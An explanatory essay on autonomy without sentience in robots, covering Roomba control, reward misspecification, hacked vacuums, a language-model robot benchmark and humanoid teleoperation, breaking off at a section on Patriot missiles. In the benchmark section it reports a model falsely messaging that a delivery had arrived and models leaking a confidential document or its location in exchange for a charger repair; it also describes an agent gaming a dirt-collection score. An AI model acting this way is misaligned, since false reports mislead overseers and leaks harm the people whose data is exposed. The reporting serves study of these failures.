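# Autonomy without sentience in military and consumer robots

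## What autonomy means in a machine, and how it differs from sentience

A thermostat that switches on a boiler, a robot vacuum cleaner that works its way round a living room and a missile that picks its own target all do their jobs without a person directing each step, but it is not obvious what people mean when they call each of them autonomous. Engineers usually mean only that a machine carries out a task without anyone steering it. Philosophers and lawyers, who used the word first, mean that someone governs himself by principles he accepts as his own. Neither meaning includes sentience, the ability to feel. *Autonomy*, an introduction published by the University of Queensland's law school in 2020, attributes much of the confusion in debates about regulating such machines to participants holding different ideas of autonomy.

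### Governing oneself and working alone

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, defined it as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself". An autonomous agent, in his sense, obeys only laws that it gives itself and that could hold for everyone. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because he fears getting caught is not acting autonomously, but he would be if he did it because he accepted honesty as a rule for everyone. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) applies Kant's definition to present-day machines and concludes that none meets it.

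Other philosophers require less for autonomy. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) summarises one account, in which people have desires and also desires about their desires. Someone who wants a third helping of food may wish she did not want it, and her autonomy lies in her power to endorse or reject the first desire in light of the second. From here on, "personal autonomy" covers this whole family of ideas, in which an agent acts on ends or principles it can recognise and endorse as its own.

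Operational autonomy is the capacity of a machine to perform a given task in its surroundings without a person directing each step. Kim and colleagues measure it by how little the human operator intervenes while the robot runs. A Roomba that vacuums its assigned area unaided is near the high end of the scale, and a teleoperated robot, which a person controls directly from a distance, is at the low end. Operational autonomy is by far the most common meaning of "autonomy" in the research literature. Of the 500 papers Kim and colleagues reviewed, 235 stated or implied a definition of autonomy, and in 178 of those it meant operational autonomy. Another 238 papers used "autonomous" only as a label, without explaining it.

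The taxonomy by Kim and colleagues has five further forms of autonomy. "Intentional" autonomy is the degree to which the robot steers by a goal that it represents internally, and "shared" autonomy is the degree to which robot and operator both steer. "Non-deterministic" autonomy is the degree to which the robot's behaviour was not specified before it started. The remaining two, "cognitive" and "physical", concern reasoning and freedom of movement. A robot that wanders with no destination, for example, has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments, one of which found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy increases, while the other found that they trust it less. They suggest that both results can be right, because one experiment seems to have varied the amount of human intervention and the other how capable of thought the robot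 appeared.

None of the six forms amounts to self-government in Kant's sense. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, explain the difference by distinguishing descriptive from normative uses of the word. Calling a robot autonomous describes how it works, while calling a hospital patient autonomous also makes a claim about how others ought to treat her, for instance that a doctor needs her consent. Anyone who infers such a claim from the description alone has derived an "ought" from an "is".

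Funk and Coeckelbergh place robots on a scale of tools that begins with the hand axe, for which the human body supplies the energy, movement and control. Powered machines and automata take over the energy and the routine movements. Robots also take over some of the problem-solving, and the most advanced set some of their own aims under human monitoring. Their example is a social robot that records how often its user forgets his door key and then, without being told to, starts memory games with him. Funk and Coeckelbergh still count this robot as a tool because its designers built it to profile users and act on the profile. They would hesitate to call a robot a tool only if it were totally autonomous, a hypothetical last step that they do not expect in the foreseeable future.

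### Autonomous at which task, and from whom

Operational autonomy is always relative to a task. The University of Queensland illustrates this with aircraft. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, so the aircraft has autonomy in flight. A better system plots a route around obstacles, which adds autonomy in navigation, and some aircraft can land themselves. People still refuel and load them. There is no point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous, although a regulator might call an aircraft autonomous, as shorthand, if it taxis, takes off, navigates and lands by itself.

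Autonomy also depends on the setting. A vacuum cleaner that manages a bedroom alone may need someone to carry it to the next room, which Kim and colleagues treat as an exchange of control between person and machine. Autonomy depends on the human operator as well, since a machine is autonomous *from* somebody. One can measure its degree by how often the operator has to step in or by how general her instructions can be. A pilot who can tell the aircraft to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane has handed over more control than one who must enter coordinates, altitudes and speeds. Similarly, a missile may fly itself to a spot that a person chose, or it may also select what to hit. Official definitions of autonomous weapons depend largely on whether the weapon selects its own targets.

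Automation is the broader term and means that a machine does work a person would otherwise do, whether or not it adjusts to circumstances. Some writers keep "automatic" for devices that follow a fixed routine and "autonomous" for those that adapt or learn. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) finds that a learning algorithm works more independently of its programmers than a coffee machine does, but she sees no absolute line between them. A thermostat, for example, is hard to classify because it responds to its surroundings but follows the same rule every time.

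Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, argued that engineers should not have borrowed the word "autonomy", at least not in the way they did. Biology, philosophy, ethics and law all use it for self-law-making, he observed, whereas robotics used it loosely for several things that already had better names. He thought that robots would eventually have to make their own laws, and not merely regulate themselves, to cope with places as changeable as the ones people live in. By using the word for existing machines, he argued, the field had deprived itself of the concept it would need to describe those future ones.

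The 238 papers that used the label without defining it suggest that his complaint about loose usage still applies 25 years later. The reasons for keeping the word are practical. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a strong notion of autonomy, which is the basis for responsibility and personhood, from a weak technical one that is relative and comes in degrees. A system can have a lot of the weak kind without raising any question about its own responsibility. The University of Queensland adds that the engineering sense covers machines that exist or soon will, so lawyers can use it to examine present problems. If they waited for machines that make their own laws, they would have nothing to regulate. The Cape Town article prefers "independent", but that word also requires specifying whom the machine is independent of, and in doing what. Putting an adjective in front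 of "autonomy" avoids most of the confusion, provided that people use it consistently.

### The control loop

An operationally autonomous machine repeats a short cycle. Sensors take a reading of the surroundings. The machine combines the reading with what it has stored from earlier readings, and the result is its internal state. From that state it selects an action, and motors, switches or other actuators carry the action out. The action changes the surroundings, or the machine's position in them, and the next reading picks up the change. In symbols, if oₜ is the reading at time t, sₜ the internal state and aₜ the action, then

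sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, oₜ) and aₜ = π(sₜ),

where u is the rule for updating the state and π the rule for selecting an action.

A thermostat set to 65 degrees Fahrenheit might turn the heating on below 64, turn it off above 66, and leave it as it was in between. At exactly 65 degrees, whether the heating runs depends on the thermostat's stored state, a single on-or-off value. A robot vacuum cleaner stores more, such as a map or an estimate of its position, and its actions are turns and forward movements. In a missile that selects its own target, the readings come from a radar or camera, the state includes the estimated positions of objects in view, and the actions include steering toward one of them. The missile's loop is far more complicated than the thermostat's and its consequences are far more serious, but both use sensor readings and a stored state to choose an action.

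A programmer can write the selection rule π, or engineers can train a model to supply it. Anyone who knows the programming language can find and check a written rule, such as "if the temperature is below 64, close the switch". To train a robot to avoid cables on the floor, engineers might collect many pictures, label the ones that contain cables, and start with a mathematical function that has a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure then changes the values little by little so that the function makes fewer mistakes on the labelled pictures. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a score instead of correct answers, and the procedure searches by trial and error for behaviour that raises it. Both training methods produce a large set of numbers in which no single line stands for "avoid cables". Müller notes that even experts typically do not know which patterns such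 a system has picked up. Many robots combine training with written rules, for instance by using a trained model to classify objects and written rules to decide what to do next.

Both methods produce programmed autonomy, meaning operational autonomy whose goals and limits people have set. People who train a model choose the examples or the score, the sensors, the possible actions and where the machine will work. Kim and colleagues use two navigating robots to show how programmed autonomy can vary. One receives exact instructions to go forward a metre, turn left and go forward again, while the other receives a destination and works out the path. The second robot's instructions leave much more open, but its programming still determines what it does in a given context.

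People can write down every rule a machine follows without foreseeing what it will do. The design gap, which is the difference between what people meant a machine to do and what it does in use, can therefore be wide. Dennett (1971) remarked in *Intentional Systems* that the best chess computers of the day had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the program. The advantage of written rules is that an investigator can later find the line that produced a move, even if nobody expected it.

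### Sentience

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. No step in the control loop requires sentience. When a robot's bumper touches a chair leg, a circuit closes, a stored value changes from 0 to 1, and the selection rule returns "reverse". An engineer can describe, build and repair this whole sequence without supposing that the collision hurt. The same goes for a robot whose program assigns a large negative number to damage, compares that number with others, and picks actions that keep the total high.

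Similarly, a person's hand pulls back from a hot stove through a reflex in the spinal cord, and the pain comes a moment later. Protective behaviour is therefore weak evidence of feeling. The loop of sensing, updating, selecting and acting does not require sentience, but it is compatible with it, since animals do all four and some of them plainly suffer.

A being can also be sentient without having personal autonomy. Müller mentions simple animals that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. In his terms, they are moral patients, beings to whom harm matters, but not moral agents, who have duties. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids stairs has operational autonomy, but there is no reason to think it has personal autonomy or sentience.

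Hardly anyone believes that vacuum cleaners or missiles have experiences, but opinion is less settled about advanced AI systems. Spiegel reports that there is no evidence so far that an AI could develop a first-person point of view, and that most philosophers reject the possibility, though she thinks they often do so without compelling arguments. There is no agreed account of what consciousness is, so nobody can say with confidence which physical systems lack it. Some scientific theories link consciousness to the sharing of information across a whole system and to the system's monitoring of its own states. Spiegel leaves open whether an AI built along those lines would have mental states of some peculiar kind. That question concerns a possible future design or a very capable present one, and it doesn't support the idea that a robot is sentient because it moves about by itself.

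### Tool, quasi-mind or mindless agent

Agency is as ambiguous a term as autonomy. In computer science, an agent is any system that takes in information about its environment and acts on that information. Spiegel quotes a standard textbook's definition of an agent as something that implements a function from sequences of perceptions to actions. By that definition, a thermostat is an agent. Philosophers normally require an agent to have intentions, and goals that it has set for itself after deliberation. Where people place a robot between these definitions affects whom they hold responsible when it does harm.

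On the tool view, a robot only carries out the instructions of its makers and users, so whatever it does is their doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a careful version of this view by the philosopher Deborah Johnson. She accepts that computers matter morally and that their design embodies intentions, but she attributes those intentions to the designers and users. People install the system, start it and give it input, and without them it would do nothing. She argues that treating the computer as a moral agent in its own right separates it from this human activity and draws attention away from the people who could change it. Her argument does not depend on designers foreseeing everything, so it is compatible with the encyclopedia's point that people regularly use technology in ways its designers never imagined.

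The quasi-mind view is that a robot wants, decides or knows things much as a person or an animal does. Few people defend it as a theory, but it shows in how people talk. Kim and colleagues report that users tend to see robots that operate independently as distinct agents with intentions and goals. Philosophers sometimes appear to encourage this. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett describes how one might explain a thermostat's behavior by saying that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise the temperature.

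That description applies what Dennett called the intentional stance. He distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. One can take the physical stance and work from the computer's material state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. One can take the design stance, assume that each part will perform its function, and follow the program through. When the program is too complicated for that, one can take the intentional stance and expect the computer to make the most rational move, given the aim of winning, the rules and the position on the board. This treats the machine as though it had beliefs and desires. Dennett said explicitly that the choice of stance is pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.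 He defined the intentional stance without claiming that the computer really has beliefs, and he adopted it regardless of whether the machine was conscious.

The intentional stance therefore lets us use the vocabulary of the quasi-mind view without accepting its conclusion. But because it assumes that the system is well designed and works as designed, it cannot predict a breakdown or a flaw. If dust jams a thermostat's switch, describing what the thermostat wants will not help anyone find the dust. Bennett adds that the vocabulary is worth using when it brings together behaviour that a physiological description would leave scattered. "It wants food" does this for an animal, which seeks food in many different ways and in response to many different stimuli. A thermostat has one kind of input and one switch, so the mechanical explanation already covers everything. More capable systems may pass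 the test more easily. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay, contends that the stance is the best available way to explain the behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett later suggested that a computer might bear moral responsibility if it could have beliefs about its own beliefs, like the fictional HAL 9000 in the film *2001*. He thought that the computers of 1997 could not.

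On the mindless-agent view, a machine can be a moral agent without free will or feeling. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes that a system is an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous one, in yet another sense of the word, can change its state without a stimulus, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its states change. An ordinary thermostat is only interactive. A system that meets all three conditions can be a moral agent, on this account, if its actions can do good or evil. It is good if all its actions respect a moral threshold, defined by what an observer can measure, and evil if any of them violates it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Floridi and Sanders compare such agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save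 a life and another dog can wreck a sofa, and people train or correct dogs without holding them morally responsible. Likewise, people could correct a bad artificial agent by modifying or deleting it, even when they cannot work out which human was at fault.

Whether a machine counts as autonomous depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning which features of the system an observer takes into account. If a vacuum cleaner alters its route after a week in a house, its owner sees a machine that has changed its rules. An engineer reading the code may see one fixed rule for revising routes. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a published reply, bases its objection on this contrast between the user's view and the designer's. According to the reply, if a fixed table governs the agent and the agent cannot modify it, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral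 agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. This seems right for assigning blame, since the designer could have written a different table. The user's view may still be more useful to someone deciding whether to switch the machine off.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible", like "autonomous", has several meanings. Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome, as a person, a storm or a broken valve can. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for the outcome, which on most accounts requires that a person had some control over it, could have known what might follow and was free to act otherwise. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and make amends, and it can fall on a person or company that does not deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders use the term too loosely when they apply it to machines that people can only correct.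 Legal liability is what the law imposes, such as damages or a penalty, and product liability rules can impose it without proof of moral fault.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, shows how causal responsibility, blame and liability can separate in practice. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. The machine was causally responsible, but nobody would blame it. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because each person's failing might not have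 been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to be a fair target of blame. With the Therac-25, several people could have acted differently, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them. A court could still hold a manufacturer liable in such a case, and patients could demand an explanation from it.

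## The robot vacuum cleaner: acting alone by following a program

The robot vacuum cleaner is a good first example of programmed autonomy because the earliest models ran a program short enough to explain almost completely. The American company iRobot launched the best-known one, the Roomba, in September 2002. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) recounts how he and his colleague Paul Sandin proposed it in 1999 and built the first prototype in two weeks with $10,000. The robot had to reach every part of the floor and avoid getting stuck.

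### Two behaviours and an arbiter

People usually vacuum in rows and remember where they have been. The first Roomba could not do this because it could not measure its own position. Jones estimates that suitable sensors would have added over $1,000 to its cost at the time. Instead, the engineers let the robot cross the room in more or less random directions and gave it plenty of time.

A robot vacuum that moves at random can cover nearly all of a floor. Suppose that the strips it sweeps fall on the floor at random, and let c be the total area swept divided by the area of the floor. The robot then misses about e⁻ᶜ of the floor. When it has swept an area equal to the whole floor (c = 1), it has missed 37 percent, because many of the strips overlap. At c = 3 it has missed 5 percent, and at c = 5 less than 1 percent. Furniture and corners make a real room harder to cover, but the robot can run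 every day.

The robot moves by running small programs that Jones calls behaviours, and it needs at least two. Cruise uses no sensor input and constantly sends the motors a command to drive forward. Escape responds to two switches on the front bumper. If the left switch closes, Escape sends a command to spin right, and if the right switch closes, to spin left. If both close, it picks a side arbitrarily, and if neither does, it sends nothing. When Cruise and Escape send commands at the same time, code called an arbiter passes on Escape's, which has the higher priority.

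Engineers call this approach behaviour-based control. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who later co-founded iRobot, introduced an influential version, the subsumption architecture, in 1986. Earlier mobile robots typically processed their sensor readings, built a model of their surroundings, planned a route and only then moved. Brooks instead divided the work into layers by task. The lowest layer avoids objects, the next makes the robot wander, and further layers explore or build maps. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and the lower ones keep working if a higher one fails. An MIT (2005) lecture shows that one layer can overrule another by suppressing its signal, which means replacing it, or by inhibiting it, which means blocking it without a replacement. Jones's arbiter, with its fixed priorities, is a simple scheme of a similar kind.

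### One cleaning run

Early Roombas could also spiral outward and follow a wall, and later models returned to a charging dock. The table gives a simplified program of this kind, with the lowest-priority behaviour at the top.

| Behaviour | When it sends a command | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Always | Drive forward |
| Spiral | From the start until the first collision | Drive in a widening circle |
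| Follow wall | For 20 seconds after every fifth collision, if a side sensor detects a wall | Stay close to the wall |
| Seek dock | When the battery is low and the robot is receiving the dock's infrared signal | Steer toward the signal |
| Escape | While a bumper switch is closed | Spin away from the contact |

The owner presses the start button in the middle of a living room. Cruise and Spiral both send commands, the arbiter passes on Spiral's, and the robot circles outward. After 40 seconds the left side of its bumper touches a chair leg. Escape takes over and the robot spins right until the switch opens. The collision has stopped Spiral, so only Cruise is left and the robot drives off across the room. It keeps bumping into things and turning away. The fifth collision is with a wall, and the robot then runs along the skirting board for 20 seconds.

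When the battery later falls below its threshold, Seek dock sends no command until the robot receives the dock's infrared signal. Cruise and Escape keep moving the robot as before until it crosses the beam and turns toward the dock. If it bumps into a shoe on the way, Escape interrupts Seek dock, which resumes once the bumper is clear and the robot detects the signal.

The robot's entire memory of a run consists of a collision count, a timer and a record of whether it has hit anything yet. Someone watching might say that it inspected the middle of the room, decided to do the edges, got tired and went looking for its dock. "Looking for" is especially misleading, because the robot moves exactly as it did while cleaning, except that one more behaviour will take control if a certain signal arrives. Some owners name their Roombas, and Jones says that when people tell him what a Roomba is thinking,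 they always imagine intentions and intricate plans that are "neither present nor necessary".

### Maps and cameras

Newer robots record where they are, usually by simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which the robot builds a map and estimates its position on it at the same time. It first predicts its new position from the rotation of its wheels. This estimate drifts because wheels slip. If the wheel readings overstate distance by 3 percent, the estimate is off by 1.5 metres after the robot has driven 50 metres in a straight line. The robot therefore compares laser or camera measurements with the map's predictions. If the map puts the wall ahead at 2.0 metres and the laser measures 2.2, the program shifts its estimate of the robot's position, the wall's position, or both, depending on how reliable each estimate has been.

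With a usable map, the robot can clean in rows, return to a spot it missed and drive straight to the dock. Its behaviour now depends on a much richer internal state. Its program searches for a route by comparing possible paths and picking a short one, using criteria that people set for what counts as a good path.

Some robots have a forward-facing camera and a trained model that recognises cables and other objects to avoid, because a map of walls and furniture does not show what is lying on the floor that day.

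### A cleaner that makes dirt

Robots like these can still do things nobody wanted, partly because people state the goal badly. In the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a cleaning agent scored by how much dirt it cleans up. They point out that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a shorter version from University of Minnesota course slides, the agent dumps the dirt it has collected and sucks it up again.

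The effect can be large even on a floor with just two squares, A and B, and one unit of dirt on each. At each step the agent can collect a unit of dirt, dump a unit, move to the other square or wait, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. One agent cleans A, moves to B, cleans it and waits. Another stays on A and alternates between collecting and dumping. Lecture notes from Drake University compare two possible scores. One counts the dirt collected, and the other gives a point for each clean square at every step and subtracts one for each move.

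| Score | Cleans both squares, then waits | Collects and dumps on A |
|---|---|---|
| Units of dirt collected | 2 | 500 |
| Clean squares at each step, minus moves | 1,997 | 500 |

The first agent earns one point after step 1. At step 2 it earns another point but loses one for moving. From step 3 both squares are clean, so it earns two points for each of the remaining 998 steps. The second agent never cleans B, and it has a clean square only after each of its 500 collecting steps. The second agent leaves the floor dirty, yet it does 250 times better than the first agent by the first score and about four times worse by the second.

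*Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on a later edition of the textbook, advises scoring what one wants to be true of the surroundings rather than how one thinks the machine should behave. Russell and Norvig observe that weighing the collected dirt is easier than determining how clean the floor is, so it is always tempting to use the worse score.

The first Roomba could not have made this mistake, because it had no way to dump dirt and its program consisted of rules, with no score to maximise. The problem arises when engineers specify a score and let a search or training procedure find the behaviour.

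The design gap has three sources, and each needs a different repair. The first is a badly stated goal, which someone has to rewrite. The second is an unforeseen setting, where the goal is sensible but the machine meets something its makers did not plan for, so someone has to extend what it can detect or do. The third is a fault or intrusion, where a part fails or an outsider gains access, and someone has to fix or secure the machine.

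### Pet waste

In 2016 Jesse Newton, a Roomba owner, published a diagram of the trail his robot left when it ran over dog mess and carried on cleaning. According to Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around People's Homes*, a spokesman for iRobot told the *Guardian* that "we see this a lot" and advised owners whose dogs make a mess indoors not to schedule the robot.

KitGuru, a technology site, explained that the robot could map a room but was poor at spotting obstacles that did not impede its motion. In the program above, something soft does not close the bumper switch, so Escape sends no command and Cruise keeps driving, even though every component works. The owners did want the robot to "visit every part of the floor" on normal days, though that goal was arguably also at fault because it was wrong for this floor. The robot had no way to recognise the exception.

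iRobot took several years to supply one. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, said that the company had first tried sensors for pressure and odour, as Apartment Therapy's *Good News* reports. When those failed, it turned to image recognition and built up a library of pictures, some of them of Play-Doh models and some that employees had taken of their own pets' waste. The result was the Roomba j7+, which iRobot announced in 2021. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* describes how the robot uses a camera and machine learning to watch for solid waste.

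The fix seems to have worked well, within limits. In *iRobot Roomba i8+ vs Roomba j7+*, the review site RTINGS compares the camera-based j7+ with the i8+, which has no object recognition. On bare floors the j7+ avoided 93 percent of obstacles and the i8+ avoided none. On carpet the j7+ avoided only 58 percent, though it always avoided the pet waste. Consumer Reports notes that the j7+ it examined could recognise only a few things, including cords, shoes, socks and pet waste, so the designers had foreseen only a few more situations than before.

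iRobot also promised a replacement if the robot failed. Its terms, in the iRobot *Pet Owner Official Promise*, cover solid cat or dog waste for up to a year after purchase, and obstacle detection must be switched on. For five years, then, the owners had dealt with the problem by cleaning up and changing their schedules. After that the manufacturer solved it, but an owner of an older model had to buy a new robot to benefit.

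### Strangers at the controls

In 2024, hackers took control of several Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuum cleaners in American cities, driving them around and shouting racial slurs at their owners through them, according to ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024). Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, first heard what sounded like a broken-up voice from his robot. Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024) reports that he then opened the app and saw a stranger using the live camera and remote control. He thought it was a glitch and rebooted the machine. Other hijacked robots chased pets, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024), which adds that security researchers had already told Ecovacs about significant flaws. The company attributed the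 break-ins to passwords that customers had reused from other services, and promised a security update.

These robots had hardly any operational autonomy while the intruder was steering them. A person was driving when one chased a dog, though someone who saw it might have thought the machine had turned vicious.

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal accidentally discovered a larger exposure while trying to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries, including their live cameras. Godwin (2026) explains in *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* that DJI's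 system had not limited each user to their own device.

Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, and DJI changed its servers. Early coverage, such as TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*, described the repair as incomplete. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reproduces a post of 11 February confirming that DJI had fixed the main vulnerability. The post put the number of exposed robots at over 10,000. The owners had done nothing wrong and could not have repaired the fault themselves.

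SharkNinja's robots had a similar weakness. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that anyone with a certificate extracted from one Shark vacuum cleaner could communicate with others in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. According to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, the researcher counted more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region within a day. About 673,000 responded in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands, though this does not prove that an attacker could have controlled them all. An attacker would first need physical access to one robot. The researcher told SharkNinja about the flaw in March 2026. Only the company could change the server settings, but it had not released a fix by the time of the article.

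Humanoid robots have such flaws too. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes how security researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of a Unitree G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range without a password.

### A language model in charge

The early Roomba could not respond to a spoken request. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs tested whether language models could, by putting six of them, one at a time, in charge of a small wheeled robot built on an iRobot base (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, *Butter-Bench*, 2025). Companies that make household robots often use a language model to plan and a second model to control the arms and joints. Andon Labs chose a robot with no arms so that it could test the planning alone. At each step the language model received information such as camera images and a map, and chose one action, such as driving forward,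 going to a map coordinate, taking a photograph or sending a message. Conventional software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance.

The job was to bring someone butter. Andon Labs divided it into five parts and also tested the whole sequence, with a limit of 15 minutes. Each model tried each task five times. For comparison, three people used a web page to steer the same robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

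| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has left his usual place | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms he has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

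On average, the people succeeded 95 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 40 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 37. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks, so the two differ by one success in 30 and their order means little. The gap between models and people is much more reliable. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60 percent success rate for reaching the kitchen to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls and the robot sometimes drifted round the corner. In one failed attempt, Grok 4 generated a message that the butter had arrived, and the robot went back to its dock six seconds later.

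Several mishaps happened in situations that nobody had foreseen. The models tried to send the robot down stairs until Andon Labs told them that it had wheels. They avoided stairs after that, but once a model moved closer to photograph some stairs as a warning and drove the robot over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that it would be impossible to list every such constraint for a more complex machine. All the models they tested in 2025 now have successors, so the scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

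The best-known episode happened during early development, before the formal tests. The robot's battery was running down, its dock had malfunctioned, and the model controlling it, Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. Its first replies sensibly recommended that someone check the dock's power supply and clear the space in front of it. After about twenty failures, it was producing pages of theatrical distress. It wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", quoted HAL 9000 from the film *2001*, described the robot as having "docking anxiety" and wrote a musical about the failed attempts, with reviews.

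This text is weak evidence that anything suffered. Language models learn from human writing, which includes film scripts about rebellious computers, therapy jargon and programmers' jokes about error messages. They also continue the text they are given. Here that text was a growing list of identical failures and the model's own increasingly silly replies, so more of the same was likely. The excerpts that Sharrock and colleagues print support this reading, because the drama followed the style of the previous reply rather than the state of the robot. The battery level stays at 19 percent from one reply to the next, while the label beside it changes from "memory corruption" to "emotional baggage".

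None of this proves that the model had no experiences, since a system that had them might write the same jokes. Settling the question would require evidence from the model's inner workings, or at least behaviour that its training text explains less easily. The episode does show that repeated failure could make the model less useful, because the parody obscured its practical advice. Andon Labs was worried at first but could not reproduce the outburst in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

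The incident gave Andon Labs an idea for another test. The company made models believe that the battery was low and the charger was broken, then offered to repair the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have recognized that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the screen but gave the laptop's exact location.

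### NEO and the person behind it

In October 2025, the American company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that is 168 centimetres tall and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X advertises it for chores such as folding laundry and tidying shelves. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried it at the company's headquarters, it did not complete any task on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything, and it still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

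1X is open about this and sells the human help as a feature called Expert Mode. By default, NEO is supposed to work by itself, using an AI model named Redwood. For a job it has not learned, the owner books a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who sees through the cameras in the robot's head and moves its body. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the employee can connect only at the agreed time and after the owner lets them in by voice or through the app. The owner can also close off rooms, and 1X promises to blur people in the picture. The sessions also serve as training data, so NEO should need less help with similar jobs later.

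It is unclear how much NEO can do alone, and most of the claims come from 1X. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that the robot will do most tasks by itself during 2026, though not very well at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says that NEO can do things like open a door, but that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected in July that the first robots would reach American homes at the end of the year, initially with operators. The Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), still described NEO in late October as working under an operator's control. The California factory is now producing robots, but SMARTmania reports that customers outside the United States will have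 to wait until at least 2027.

Buyers could easily think a robot like NEO is more autonomous than it is. A video of NEO loading a dishwasher looks the same whether Redwood or a person is moving the arms. People imagine that a Roomba makes plans when it only follows a few rules, but they would be right to suspect intelligence behind NEO's movements in Expert Mode, because an employee in a headset is controlling it. Tesla created the same uncertainty in October 2024, when its Optimus robots served drinks at a company event. People partly controlled the robots, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage. TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* reports that the programmer John Carmack has suggested machines like NEO would, for now, be better described as remotely guided domestic services.

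The description also affects who is responsible for an accident. If NEO breaks a glass during an Expert Mode session, the operator may have moved its hand carelessly, but if Redwood was in control, responsibility depends on the robot's training, its testing and the owner's instructions. Lights around NEO's ears change colour when a 1X employee is connected, but this helps only people who know what the colours mean.

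## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: an automatic system shoots down friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named the dead as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had listed avoiding Patriot missiles among his main concerns in his last e-mail home. As with the NEO robot, determining who was responsible starts with finding out which steps were taken by a person and which by a program.

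### How a battery engages a target

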